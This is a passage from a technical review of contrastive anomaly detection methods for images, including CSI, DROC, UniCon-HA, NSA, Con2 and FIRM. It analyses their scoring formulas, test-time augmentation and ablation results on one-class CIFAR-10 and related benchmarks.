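Let $q_r(v) = \lambda_r n_r(v) + \kappa_r \ell_r(v)$, which collects everything CSI computes for a view at rotation $r$. If $T$ is a random combination of crop, flip and colour change, the full score is

$$\bar{n}(x) = \mathbb{E}_T\big[n_{\mathrm{CSI}}(T(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\sum_r q_r(R_r T(x))\Big].$$

The expression inside the brackets is a matched sum, in which each rotated view is scored by the function for its own rotation. By the argument in the previous section, rotating the test image generally changes this sum. The expectation outside the brackets is a plain average, because the same function $n_{\mathrm{CSI}}$ scores every random view.

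Only the plain average is reliably invariant, and only to the changes that $T$ makes. The expected score is exactly invariant to mirroring, because the program mirrors half of all views. It is only approximately invariant to slight shifts and changes of colour, and using a limited number of random views adds sampling error.

Suppose every view of a car has a norm of 10, every $\lambda_r$ is 0.1, and the nearest training feature has a similarity of 0.9 when the orientations match and 0.2 when they don't. An upright car then has a contrastive score of 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. If the car is upside down, the program compares each of its four views with training images in the wrong orientation, and the score falls to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Also averaging over rotations of the test image would erase this difference, as it would with the early detectors.

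The norm works differently. An upright car and an upside-down one have the same four rotated views, and therefore the same four norms. In the example, both get 4 if the score uses norms only. With equal weights, a sum of norms over the four rotations is a plain average up to a constant factor, so it is exactly invariant to those rotations. The weights on CIFAR-10 are nearly equal, so the norm-only version, which got 92.70%, must have been almost unable to tell an upside-down car from an upright one. (The 93.32% for both factors agrees with the 93.3% for the full contrastive score below, so the norm-only version presumably also summed over rotations.)

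The matching adds little to the contrastive score on this benchmark, at least once the encoder has trained on rotated copies. That makes sense because the anomalies are different kinds of object, such as frogs and ships, rather than upside-down cars. On a production line where parts must arrive upright, the similarity and the rotation classifier would matter much more.

### The score ablation

Tack and colleagues tested the parts of the score on one-class CIFAR-10, using the same fully trained networks each time:

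| Score | Views | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
| Base score | One sample | 91.3% |
| Contrastive score | Rotations and random views | 93.3% |
| Classifier score | Rotations and random views | 93.8% |
| Combined score | Rotations and random views | 94.3% |

The rise from 91.3% to 93.3% may not come from the rotations alone. The base score uses a single sample, while the other three use four rotations and an average over random views, so the comparison changes both the matched sum and the plain average. No row uses only one of the two.

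The lower rows are easier to compare because they use the same views. The classifier score is half a point better than the contrastive score, and adding the contrastive score to it brings another half a point.

Much of CSI's advantage comes from training rather than scoring. Plain SimCLR got 87.9% with the base score, and CSI's networks got 91.3% with the same score. The CSI result used only one sample, whereas Tack and colleagues normally average over random views and presumably did so for SimCLR. The change in scoring accounts for the remaining 3 or so of the 6.4 points between SimCLR and CSI.

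Training with both losses also improves detection with either score. A network trained only to classify rotations got 88.6% with the classifier score, close to the 88.4% that Tack and colleagues measured for the older rotation detector. A network trained with both losses got 93.8% with the same score. The contrastive score improved less, from 91.6% with the contrastive loss alone to 93.3% with both.

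In one test, all of ImageNet-30 was the normal data and photographs of places were the anomalies. CSI scored 78.3%, while rotation prediction scored 52.6% and GOAD 51.0%, both close to chance. The older methods probably did so badly because landscapes and rooms usually have a clear top and bottom, and rotation prediction is weak at detecting anomalies with an obvious upright direction.

Similar-looking classes are still hard for CSI. When cats are the normal class, its AUROC is only 67.0% against dogs, and when deer are normal, it is 69.0% against horses. The AUROC also depends on which class in a pair is normal. With cars as the normal class, it is 95.0% against trucks, but with trucks as the normal class, it is only 72.3% against cars.

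### Forty views

A separate experiment varied the number of samples per test image:

| Samples | Crop area | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 4 | Random, 8–100% | 92.22% | 87.36% |
| 40 | Random, 8–100% | 94.13% | 89.51% |
| 40 | Fixed at 54% | 94.31% | 89.55% |

The paper doesn't specify how the 40 samples divide between rotations and random views, but the code does. The evaluation command published by Tack and colleagues uses ten random samples with the crop area fixed at 54%. A modified copy of their code makes all four rotations of each random sample, which gives 10 × 4 = 40 views. Four samples would then be one random view at each rotation.

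If so, the first two rows of the table isolate the effect of plain averaging. Both use the full matched sum and differ only in the number of random views per rotation. Increasing that number from one to ten raised the AUROC by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100.

In the score ablation, the combined score with one random view per rotation reached 92.22%, just 0.9 points above the base score, although it adds three more rotations and the classifier. The other 2.1 points, which brought the result to 94.31%, came with the extra random views and the fixed crop size. Roughly two-thirds of the gain from CSI's scoring may therefore be due to plain averaging. This is only an estimate, because the base score's single sample may have used a milder crop than the four-sample version, and the extra random views might have helped less, or more, without the rotations.

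The variance model from the section on when averaging helps gives a rough estimate of how much additional views could improve the results. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variances for each view, an AUROC of 92.22% with one random view and 94.13% with ten would mean that about a fifth of the variance of a one-view score came from the choice of view. Unlimited views would then reach about 94.4%, so ten already capture most of the benefit. Five random views, or 20 in total, would give about 93.9% for half the computation. The CIFAR-100 results also imply a share of about a fifth.

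Fixing the crop area brought much smaller gains, 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on CIFAR-100. Tack and colleagues chose 54% because it is the midpoint of the range used in training, and argue that rare, extreme crops add noise. A CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide, so a crop covering 8% of its area is about 9 pixels wide, while one covering 54% is 23 or 24 pixels wide. The CIFAR-100 results come from a single training run, so the 0.04-point gain means little.

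The code copy also departs from the formula in the paper. For each rotation, it averages the *features* of the ten random views and then finds the nearest training feature, whereas the formula scores each view separately and averages the scores. This changes the contrastive score because that score takes a maximum over training images, but it doesn't affect the classifier score because averaging logits gives the same result in either order.

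Suppose one random view scores 8 against the first of two training images and 2 against the second, while another view scores 2 and 8. The formula takes each view's highest score and averages them, which gives 8. The code averages the views' features first, which gives a score of 5 against each training image, so the maximum is 5. The code therefore gives a high score only when a single training image matches the views well on average, which is a stricter test. The paper reports no experiment comparing the two versions.

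### The cost of a test image

CSI passes each test image through the network 40 times, once per view. The detector with rotations and shifts that Hendrycks and colleagues tested needs 36 passes, Golan and El-Yaniv's needs 72, and a detector that scores only the original image needs one. CSI also needs reference features for the training images, again at four rotations with ten random views each. For the 5,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class, that takes 200,000 passes, but CSI only has to make them once.

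To shorten the search for the nearest training feature, Tack and colleagues clustered the training features and kept only the cluster centres. With the number of centres set to 1% of the number of training images, or 50 per rotation for a CIFAR-10 class, the AUROC was 94.22%, compared with 94.31% for the full set. On ImageNet-30 it fell from 91.63% to 91.06%. Clustering saves memory and comparisons but still requires all 40 network passes, which probably account for most of the computation on small datasets like these.

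### Labelled data

CSI also has a version for normal data with class labels, such as all ten classes of CIFAR-10. Training pulls the features of two views together if they show the same class in the same rotation, and pushes them apart otherwise. For example, it pulls upright cats toward other upright cats but pushes them away from upside-down ones. Tack and colleagues then train two linear classifiers on the learned features. One has an output for each of the ten classes, and the other has 40 outputs, one for each pair of class and rotation, such as "cat turned by 90 degrees".

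The cheaper way to score an image is to run the ten-output classifier on the original and use the largest probability as the normality score. The other way uses all four rotations. For the view rotated by 90 degrees, the program takes only the ten logits that stand for a class turned by 90 degrees, and it does the same for the other rotations. It averages the four sets of ten logits and turns the result into probabilities:

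$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{4}\sum_r \ell^{(r)}(R_r x)\Big)_y,$$

where $\ell^{(r)}(v)$ is the list of ten class logits for rotation $r$. In spite of the factor of 1/4, this is a matched sum inside the softmax, because each view uses different outputs of the classifier. There is no average over random crops.

| CIFAR-10 with labels | Passes | Accuracy | AUROC against CIFAR-100 |
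|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contrastive training without rotations | 1 | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| CSI, original image | 1 | 94.8% | 90.5% |
| CSI, four rotations | 4 | 96.1% | 92.2% |

Using four rotations removed a quarter of the classification errors and raised the AUROC by 1.7 points, but took four times the computation. The AUROC also rose for all six other sets of anomalies tested with CIFAR-10, by 1.4 to 1.6 points, and for all eight tested with ImageNet-30, by 0.2 to 3.7 points. The calibration error, which measures the typical gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 4.40% to 3.50% on CIFAR-10.

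These gains can't come from averaging over crops, but they don't isolate the effect of the rotations either. The single-pass result uses the ten-output classifier, while the four-rotation result uses the 40-output one, which might do better even on the original image alone. Running the 40-output classifier on only that image and reading only its ten upright outputs would test this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

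The change in training adds no computation at test time and raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100 by about as much, from 88.6% to 90.5%. But it didn't help against house numbers, where CSI with one pass got 96.5%, below the 97.3% for contrastive training without rotations. The four-rotation version got 97.9%.

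## Unilateral aggregation: pulling only normal data together

CSI's contrastive loss treats every photograph as a class of its own. When the normal data are cars, it pushes each car's features away from those of every other car. But detection is easier if the cars lie close together and everything else lies far away. *Unilaterally Aggregated Contrastive Learning with Hierarchical Augmentation for Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) raises this objection to CSI and the closely related DROC. It proposes UniCon-HA, which uses *virtual outliers*, normal images altered by a distribution-shifting transformation to stand in for anomalies. In this example, they are cars rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Training pulls the upright cars together and pushes the rotated ones away from them and from one another.

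Wang and colleagues argue that the earlier methods do only part of this. DROC spreads out the rotated cars, but it also spreads out the upright ones. CSI's rotation classifier keeps the upright cars on one side of a boundary, but they can lie anywhere on that side, so they can still be far apart.

### DROC's own account

Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) had already made much the same criticism of ordinary contrastive learning when they introduced DROC in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*. Dividing a feature vector by its length turns it into a point on a sphere. As the number of negatives grows, the part of the loss that pushes views apart is smallest when these points cover the sphere evenly. Sohn and colleagues point out that every anomaly then has an inlier nearby.

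Suppose the sphere is a circle, with twelve training images of cars spaced evenly around it. Every point on the circle is within 15 degrees of a car, so a frog image has a cosine similarity of at least about 0.97 to its nearest car. If the cars all lie within a 20-degree arc, a frog image on the opposite side has a similarity of about −0.98.

The problem is less severe in high dimensions than on a circle. If 5,000 points are spread at random over a sphere in 128 dimensions, the one nearest to a new random point has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Detection can still work if a new car lands closer to the training cars than a frog does, though an even spread makes this harder. The argument also applies only to the directions of the features. CSI's score uses their lengths too, which worked well even on their own.

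One way DROC reduces uniformity is by adding rotated copies of every image and contrasting them as if they were separate images, as CSI's contrastive loss also does. Tack and colleagues see these copies as examples of anomalies, whereas Sohn and colleagues see them as a way to make the upright images occupy less of the sphere. To support their view, Sohn and colleagues also treated mirrored copies, which are still normal photographs, as separate images. This raised the AUROC to 90.7%, which is hard to explain if the copies help only by resembling anomalies.

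Sohn and colleagues also recommend small batches, because larger ones contain more negatives, which spread the data more evenly. A batch size of 32 worked best, while batches smaller than 16 gave the encoder too little to learn from. They score the encoder's output instead of the output of the projection head, the small network on top of the encoder whose output the loss is computed on. With ordinary contrastive learning and large batches, the projection head's output was nearly uniform and its AUROC was only slightly above 50%.

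DROC scores a test image by estimating the density of the training features around it, or by using a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training features. Both methods score only the original image. Training with rotated copies raised the AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 from 89.0% to 92.5%, and training with both mirrored and rotated copies raised it to 93.7%.

Still, DROC doesn't fully answer the objection. Rotated copies reduce the pressure to push upright cars apart, but they don't remove it. In a batch like CSI's, 254 of the 1,022 negatives for an upright car are views of other upright cars.

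### The unilateral loss

UniCon-HA turns those 254 negatives into positives. Let $z_i$ be the feature vector of view $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $P(i)$ be the set of views that should be close to it. If view $i$ is upright, $P(i)$ contains every other upright view in the batch. If it is rotated, $P(i)$ contains only its partner, the other random view of the same photograph in the same rotation. The loss for view $i$ is

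$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \ne i}\exp(z_i^\top z_a/\tau)},$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the other views in the batch. Wang and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.5. For rotated views, this is the SimCLR loss. For upright views, it is a *supervised contrastive loss*, which normally uses class labels to decide which images to pull together.

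To see the difference, suppose an upright view of a car has just three other views to compare with. Its partner has a similarity of 0.9, a rotated car has 0.1, and the similarity of another upright car varies:

| Similarity of the other upright car | Loss if it is a negative | Loss if it is a positive |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The ordinary loss falls as the two cars move apart, while the unilateral loss falls as they move together.

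Without virtual outliers, an encoder could minimize this loss by giving every image the same features, which would make a frog indistinguishable from a car. Every view in the batch would be a positive for every other, and the loss for each view is then smallest when all the similarities are equal. Virtual outliers rule out this solution because the encoder has to separate the rotated cars from the upright ones.

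But they don't determine where the encoder puts an upright frog. An encoder that recognises only which way up an image is could put all the upright cars at one point, with the frog among them, and all the rotated cars elsewhere. A tight cluster helps only if anomalies stay out of it. As with rotation prediction, the reason to expect this is that the encoder probably has to learn features of cars to do the task.

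UniCon-HA performs worse with fewer virtual outliers. In *Supplementary Material for Unilaterally Aggregated Contrastive Learning with Hierarchical Augmentation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues reduced the number of virtual outliers by leaving some images unrotated. AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.4% with the full number to 94.5% with three-quarters, 92.6% with half and 91.3% with a quarter. The total drop of 4.1 points is almost four times UniCon-HA's lead over CSI.

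### Weights for stray views

A random crop can miss the object. If a crop of a plane contains only sky, pulling it toward the other planes teaches the encoder that sky is normal. Milder crops would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues argue that strong augmentation helps the encoder to group different images of the same kind of object. They therefore keep the strong crops and give each upright view a weight based on its similarity to the other upright views:

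$$w_i = \frac{\sum_{j \ne i}\exp(z_i^\top z_j/\tau_w)}{\sum_k \sum_{j \ne k}\exp(z_k^\top z_j/\tau_w)}.$$

The temperature $\tau_w$ is also 0.5, and the weights add up to 1.

In an example with three upright views, A and B show most of a plane and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. C shows mostly sky and has a similarity of 0.1 to both. The corresponding exponentials are $e^{1.8} = 6.05$ and $e^{0.2} = 1.22$.

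| View | Sum of exponentials | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 6.05 + 1.22 = 7.27 | 0.43 |
| B | 6.05 + 1.22 = 7.27 | 0.43 |
| C | 1.22 + 1.22 = 2.44 | 0.14 |

A lower temperature would make the weights more extreme. At 0.1, C would get a weight of only 0.0003.

Each pair of views then counts in proportion to the product of its weights, which is 0.18 for A and B but 0.06 for A and C. The published formula has this product inside the logarithm, where fixed weights could not make a view favour one partner over another. Moving it in front gives the behaviour that Wang and colleagues describe:

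$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\mathrm{soft}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_{p} w_i w_p}\sum_{p \in P(i)} w_i w_p \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \ne i}\exp(z_i^\top z_a/\tau)}.$$

Even in this form, the weights have less effect than the products suggest, because $w_i$ cancels. In the loss for A, the pull toward B counts for 75% and the pull toward C for 25%, instead of half each. But in the loss for C, the pulls toward A and B still count for half each, so training draws the patch of sky toward the planes at full strength. The weights mainly reduce how strongly training draws the planes toward the sky.

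In one training batch, the planes with the highest weights were clearly visible, and many of the lowest-weighted views showed background. But a low weight doesn't prove that the crop missed the object. An unusual plane can also get a low weight, because it is far from most other planes.

### Stronger augmentation in deeper layers

The ResNet-18 encoder has four stages, which process an image one after another. UniCon-HA attaches a projection head to each and computes a separate loss there, using stronger augmentation at deeper stages:

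| Stage | Smallest crop, as a share of the image | Largest change in brightness, contrast or saturation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 54% | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 8% | 40% |

The total loss is a weighted average of the losses at each stage, and the soft weights apply only at the fourth stage. The reasoning is that early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, which survive mild changes, while later layers can recognise an object from a small part of it. Wang and colleagues compare this to curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones, but here the easy and hard examples go to different layers at the same time.

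The extra views make training slower. Ryser, Sutter and colleagues (2024) report in *Anomaly Detection by Context Contrasting* that CIFAR-10 runs averaged 16 hours for UniCon-HA and 8 for CSI, on a mixture of graphics cards.

### The test score

At test time, UniCon-HA discards all four projection heads and compares the encoder's output $f(x)$ with the stored training features:

$$n(x) = \max_m \mathrm{sim}(f(x_m), f(x)).$$

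This is a normality score. It uses neither the length of the features nor a rotation classifier, so it is much simpler than CSI's.

The formula describes one pass over one image, but the published results probably use more than one pass per image. Wang and colleagues say in one sentence that "an ensemble of representations by test-time augmentation" improves performance, and cite CSI and GOAD as precedents. They don't specify whether the views are rotations, random crops or both, how many there are, or whether the detector averages features or scores. They also don't compare results with and without the extra views in the paper or its supplement.

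Ryser and colleagues, who ran the published code, say that UniCon-HA uses 40 test-time augmentations by default, the same number as CSI. If these are also ten random views at each of four rotations, the score includes a matched sum as well as a plain average. Either way, the effect of averaging on UniCon-HA's results is unknown.

### Results and ablations

UniCon-HA reached 95.4% on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 94.3% for CSI. It also scored higher than CSI on CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes (92.4% vs. 89.6%) and on ImageNet-30 (93.2% vs. 91.6%). It misordered about a fifth fewer pairs than CSI on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter fewer on CIFAR-100. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was largest for cats, from 86.4% to 89.5%, and smallest for cars, from 99.1% to 99.2%. On CIFAR-100, UniCon-HA outperformed CSI on 18 of the 20 classes.

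The ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the parts of the training method:

| Training | Without rotation classifier | With rotation classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every image contrasted with every other | 92.4% | 94.3% |
| Unilateral loss at the last stage | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| Unilateral loss at the last three stages | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| The same, with soft weights | 95.4% | 95.3% |

The unilateral loss accounts for most of the gain. Without a rotation classifier, applying it to only the last stage adds 2.4 points, while the extra stages and the soft weights add 0.3 points each. Those smaller gains are about as large as the variation between training runs that Wang and colleagues report for single classes, so the order of the bottom rows is not very informative. The full method uses only the last three stages, although the paper describes it as using all four.

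The rotation classifier adds 1.9 points to ordinary contrastive training but nothing to the unilateral loss. This supports the claim that CSI's classifier helps by pulling the upright images together, which the unilateral loss does directly. However, the 94.3% in the table matches CSI's published result exactly, and if Wang and colleagues copied it, it also reflects CSI's more complicated score.

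Wang and colleagues tested whether all normal data can be treated as one class when the data contain several kinds of object. They used all ten CIFAR-10 classes as normal, without labels, so training pulled frogs and ships together. The AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 90.3%, compared with 89.2% for CSI. Against house numbers, it was 99.5%, slightly below CSI's 99.8%. With ImageNet-30 as the normal data and photographs of places as the anomalies, it was 84.5%, compared with 78.3% for CSI. Treating several classes as one therefore doesn't have to erase the differences between them, perhaps because the encoder never pulls them together completely.

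### Compact features without virtual outliers

Rotated copies can't serve as virtual outliers if the normal data look the same in every orientation. In *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)*, Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to get compact features without virtual outliers, and produced some of the best evidence that compactness matters.

Yousef and colleagues trained SimCLR on single CIFAR-10 classes for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). The AUROC peaked within a few hundred epochs and then fell a long way. To test whether the features had become worse, they trained a linear classifier on them to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes, and its accuracy hardly changed. However, the features had spread steadily more evenly over the sphere. They still contained the information needed to tell a frog from a car, but distance to the nearest training car no longer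 separated the two.

They also tried SimSiam, which pulls matching views together without using negatives. Its features spread out much more slowly, and its AUROC stayed close to its peak.

Their remedy is to scale the encoder's output to length 1 before it enters the projection head. The encoder can then lower the loss only by changing the direction of its features, not their length. On one-class CIFAR-10, this raised SimCLR from 86.3% to 88.9%. SimSiam, which got a second scaling step after its projection head, rose from 89.5% to 91.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, however, SimSiam fell from 95.9% to 95.0%.

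The benefit was much larger when a tenth of the training images were unlabelled anomalies. SimCLR's AUROC on CIFAR-10 then rose from 65.6% to 79.8%. This is expected from the geometry. If frogs are the anomalies, other frogs can match the unlabelled ones in the training set, and an even spread makes those matches easier to find.

Yousef and colleagues also proposed a replacement for test-time augmentation that needs only one pass through the network. Their detector takes the features the network already computes at each layer, scores them against the training data, rescales the scores using the range of the training scores, and adds them up. They list CSI at 160 passes, but its published settings and the count by Ryser and colleagues both suggest 40.

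| Detector | Passes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, a tenth of training images anomalous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SimSiam, scaled, last layer | 1 | 91.7% | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| SimSiam, scaled, summed layers | 1 | 92.5% | 86.6% | 88.5% |
| SimCLR with rotated negatives, scaled, last layer | 1 | 92.9% | 87.0% | 83.9% |
| SimCLR with rotated negatives, scaled, summed layers | 1 | 93.0% | 89.4% | 87.8% |
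| CSI | 40 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 84.5% |

The best one-pass detector comes within 0.2 points of CSI on CIFAR-100, but only when trained with rotated copies of the images. SimSiam with scaling doesn't need rotated copies, but it scores 1.8 points below CSI on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points below on CIFAR-100.

Summing over layers combines different scores of a single view. This can cancel errors that differ between layers, but not errors they share, such as when a lamppost at the edge of the picture raises the score at every layer. It also doesn't make the score invariant to any transformation. The gains with anomalies in the training data may come partly from the distance to the average training feature, which the combined score can include and which Yousef and colleagues found especially robust in that situation.

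### Two normal contexts

Ryser and colleagues object to virtual outliers for a different reason: nobody knows in advance what real anomalies will look like. Their method, Con2, also transforms the normal images, but treats the results as normal images in a second context. The transformation must make images look clearly different from the originals while keeping similar images similar to each other. Turning a photograph of a car upside down meets both conditions, and inverting its colours usually does too.

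One part of the loss gathers all the upright cars into one cluster and all the upside-down cars into another. A second part, with its own projection head, pulls each car's upright and upside-down views together. Each car should then have the same relative position in both clusters. An anomaly may fit one cluster by chance, but it is less likely to fit both.

The score uses 40 random views, half of the original image and half of the transformed one. The detector compares each view with training images that have had the same transformation. Averaging these distances gives a matched sum over the two contexts and a plain average over random views. Ryser and colleagues say that the extra views improve detection but don't report the result without them.

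Con2 reached 95.3% on one-class CIFAR-10 with upside-down images as the second context, and 94.6% with inverted colours. The 95.3% was the highest average in the Con2 paper's comparison, so UniCon-HA must have scored lower there than the 95.4% that Wang and colleagues report, possibly by very little.

The medical results differ much more:

| Method | Pneumonia in chest X-rays | Malignant skin lesions |
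|---|---:|---:|
| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| CSI | 73.9% | 92.3% |
| UniCon-HA | 86.4% | 91.1% |
| Con2, upside down | 92.8% | 83.3% |
| Con2, inverted colours | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| Con2, equalised brightness | 93.9% | 90.5% |

On X-rays, both methods that use rotated virtual outliers did worse than plain SimCLR. Telling an upright chest from a rotated one is easy and may require no features that pneumonia would change. On skin lesions, turning the images upside down worked poorly for Con2. Ryser and colleagues explain that people photograph lesions from any angle, so the two contexts look the same. That seems right, but it should be an equal problem for the rotations in CSI and UniCon-HA, which did well on the same images. Whether the data have an upright direction therefore isn't enough to predict the AUROC.

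### The unilateral loss with averaging measured

*Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* presents FIRM, a method that uses the same positives and negatives as UniCon-HA but no soft weights or extra stages. The paper includes two comparisons that the UniCon-HA paper lacks.

Virtual outliers, here rotated images, need to stay apart from each other as well as from the inliers. With the same score on a single view, the AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 was 92.2% when training contrasted every image with every other and 93.4% with the unilateral loss. It fell to 86.5% when training also pulled all the rotated images into a single class, and was 92.5% when each rotation had its own class. On photographs of cats and dogs, using a single class for rotated images reduced the AUROC to 58.2%, from 90.4% with the unilateral loss.

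The same pattern held for industrial defects, where the virtual outliers were normal images with patches blended in from elsewhere. On whole images from MVTec-AD, the unilateral loss scored 95.0%, compared with 90.0% for ordinary contrast and 84.3% with all the virtual outliers in one class. On the screws, the figures were 96.7%, 72.7% and 39.8%, respectively.

The other comparison isolates test-time augmentation. The paper gives relative changes, which work out to about these AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

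| Training | Original image | Four rotations | Four rotations, ten crops each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every image contrasted with every other | 92.2% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Unilateral loss | 93.4% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Unilateral loss, outside images as outliers | 97.4% | 96.1% | 95.9% |

In the first two rows, the matched sum over rotations helps more than the plain average over crops, and it helps far more after unilateral training. Going from one pass to four adds about 1.6 points, and the next 36 passes add only about 0.3. In CSI, by contrast, going from one random view per rotation to ten added 1.9 points, but CSI started from a single random crop that might cover as little as 8% of the image, while FIRM started from the whole image, which is usually a better view.

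In the last row, unrelated photographs from outside the dataset replace the rotated cars as virtual outliers. Training then doesn't push the encoder to organise images by rotation, and rotating the test image makes detection worse.

These results also affect the comparison between UniCon-HA and DROC. FIRM's main result on CIFAR-10 is 95.4%, the same as UniCon-HA's and 2.9 points above DROC's 92.5%. But DROC's result uses one pass. With one pass, FIRM leads DROC by only 0.9 points and falls slightly behind DROC's version with mirrored copies, which reaches 93.7%.

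The matching 95.4% suggests that soft weights and extra stages may be unnecessary on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, FIRM got 91.0%, below UniCon-HA's 92.4%. The FIRM paper cites UniCon-HA but leaves it out of its results table, where FIRM has the highest AUROC on every dataset.

### One-class CIFAR-10 in 2025 and 2026

A fair ranking has to separate detectors by what they learned from:

| Method | Year | Images beyond the normal class | AUROC |
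|---|---:|---|---:|
| CSI | 2020 | None | 94.3% |
| UniCon-HA | 2023 | None | 95.4% |
| Con2 | 2024 | None | 95.3% |
| FIRM | 2025 | None | 95.4% |
| UniCon-HA with outside images | 2023 | 300,000 unlabelled | 96.9% |
| FIRM with outside images | 2025 | 300,000 unlabelled | 97.6% |
| PANDA | 2020 | Pretrained network | 96.2% |
| MSC | 2021 | Pretrained network | 97.2% |

Among these methods, the best result from training from scratch on the normal class alone was 95.4% in 2023, and none had exceeded it by 2025. All four results from this kind of training also use several views per test image. In 2026, the large-margin SVDD paper still listed CSI and MSC for comparison.

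The outside images come from a large collection of small photographs, minus any that are also in CIFAR-10. The remaining images can still show frogs and ships, as can the images used to pretrain a network. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that pretrained detectors solve an easier problem than the benchmark's, in which anomalies are unlike anything seen in training. This is no reason for someone who just needs a working detector to avoid pretraining.

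A better reason for caution is that pretrained features can fail on unfamiliar kinds of images. Yousef and colleagues ran the one-class test on photographs of house numbers, with one digit as the normal class. Six pretrained networks, including one trained on a billion images and one adapted to the normal data, scored between 61% and 70%. SimSiam with scaling, trained from scratch, scored 94.9%. CLIP is a large model trained on images and text, and a detector based on it scored 71.2% on the chest X-rays that Ryser and colleagues used, almost 20 points below plain SimCLR.

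## What averaging adds when the model has already learned an invariance

CSI and similar detectors average scores over crops and colour changes that their encoders were already trained to be invariant to. Networks learn this invariance only partly, and they learn it on normal data, so scores can still differ between views of an image. With perfect invariance, every view would get the same score and averaging would add nothing. The effect of averaging therefore depends on whether the model has learned to be invariant to the change for all inputs, invariant only for normal inputs, or sensitive to it.

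### Four views of a car and a frog

Suppose a detector converts every photograph to greyscale before scoring it, and the four views of each photograph differ only in colour saturation and have the same greyscale version. The car scores 0.3 in all four views and the frog scores 0.6, so their means are also 0.3 and 0.6. Averaging quadruples the computation without changing any score, so the AUROC can't change either.

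Suppose an encoder has learned from photographs of cars to ignore cropping, so four crops of a car all score 0.3. The encoder has never trained on frogs, so its output for a frog can still depend on the crop, and four crops of a frog score 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. Their mean is also 0.3, so the mean doesn't separate the two images. The standard deviation does, because it is 0 for the car and 0.16 for the frog.

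Averaging can still help here if frogs score higher than cars on average, but it helps less. In the variance model from the section on when averaging helps, with a gap of 2 and all variances equal to 1, averaging over unlimited views raises the AUROC from 84.1% to 92.1%. If the inliers have no view error, the AUROC rises only from 87.6% to 92.1%.

If an encoder has learned to distinguish rotations, averaging scores measured against upright images can make an anomaly look more normal than a normal image. Suppose cars are the normal class and the anomaly score is the distance to the nearest upright training car. An upright car scores 0.1, but its three rotated views each score 0.9 because training has pushed rotated cars away from upright ones. A frog scores 0.5 upright and 0.7 in each of the other rotations. The average is 0.7 for the car and 0.65 for the frog, so the frog ranks as more normal,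 although the upright scores alone give the right order. Comparing each view with training cars in the same rotation avoids this. If the car then scores 0.1 in every rotation and the frog 0.5, the scores sum to 0.4 for the car and 2.0 for the frog.

### Training an encoder to ignore or notice a change

Tack and colleagues measured how much it matters in training whether the encoder learns to ignore a transformation or to notice it. They started from plain SimCLR, which gets 87.9% on one-class CIFAR-10, and added one transformation at a time. To teach the encoder to ignore a transformation, they included it among the random changes that produce matching views. To teach it to notice the transformation, they used the transformed copies as negatives, as CSI does with rotations.

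| Added transformation | Trained to ignore it | Trained to notice it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blanking out a patch | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Keeping only edges | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| Random noise | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Blur | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Shuffling the parts of the image | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Rotation | 76.5% | 94.3% |

Training the encoder to be invariant to rotation lowers performance by 11.4 points, while training it to distinguish rotations raises it by 6.4. The anomalies aren't rotated cars, so rotation invariance must also remove features that help to recognise objects. An encoder that gives an upright car and an upside-down car the same features can't rely on the roof being above the wheels. To be invariant to shuffling, it has to discard most of the information about how the parts fit together, which probably leaves textures and colours.

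Sensitivity to a transformation helped in every row of the table, but it doesn't help on all data. On photographs of textures, where a rotated patch looks like any other patch, training with rotated negatives made detection worse than with plain SimCLR. Adding noise, blur or shuffling to rotation also helped little, with an AUROC on CIFAR-10 between 94.6% and 94.7%.

Other invariances are indispensable. Tack and colleagues also removed transformations that SimCLR normally learns to ignore, or used them as negatives instead. Wang and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the complete CSI method and with UniCon-HA:

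| Change in training | SimCLR | CSI | UniCon-HA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 87.9% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Crops removed | 55.7% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Crops as negatives | – | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| Colour changes removed | 78.8% | 90.2% | 91.5% |
| Colour changes as negatives | – | 87.3% | 90.4% |
| Mirroring removed | – | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| Mirroring as negatives | – | 86.2% | 87.4% |
| Grey conversion removed | 78.4% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
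| Grey conversion as negatives | 88.3% | 88.7% | 92.0% |

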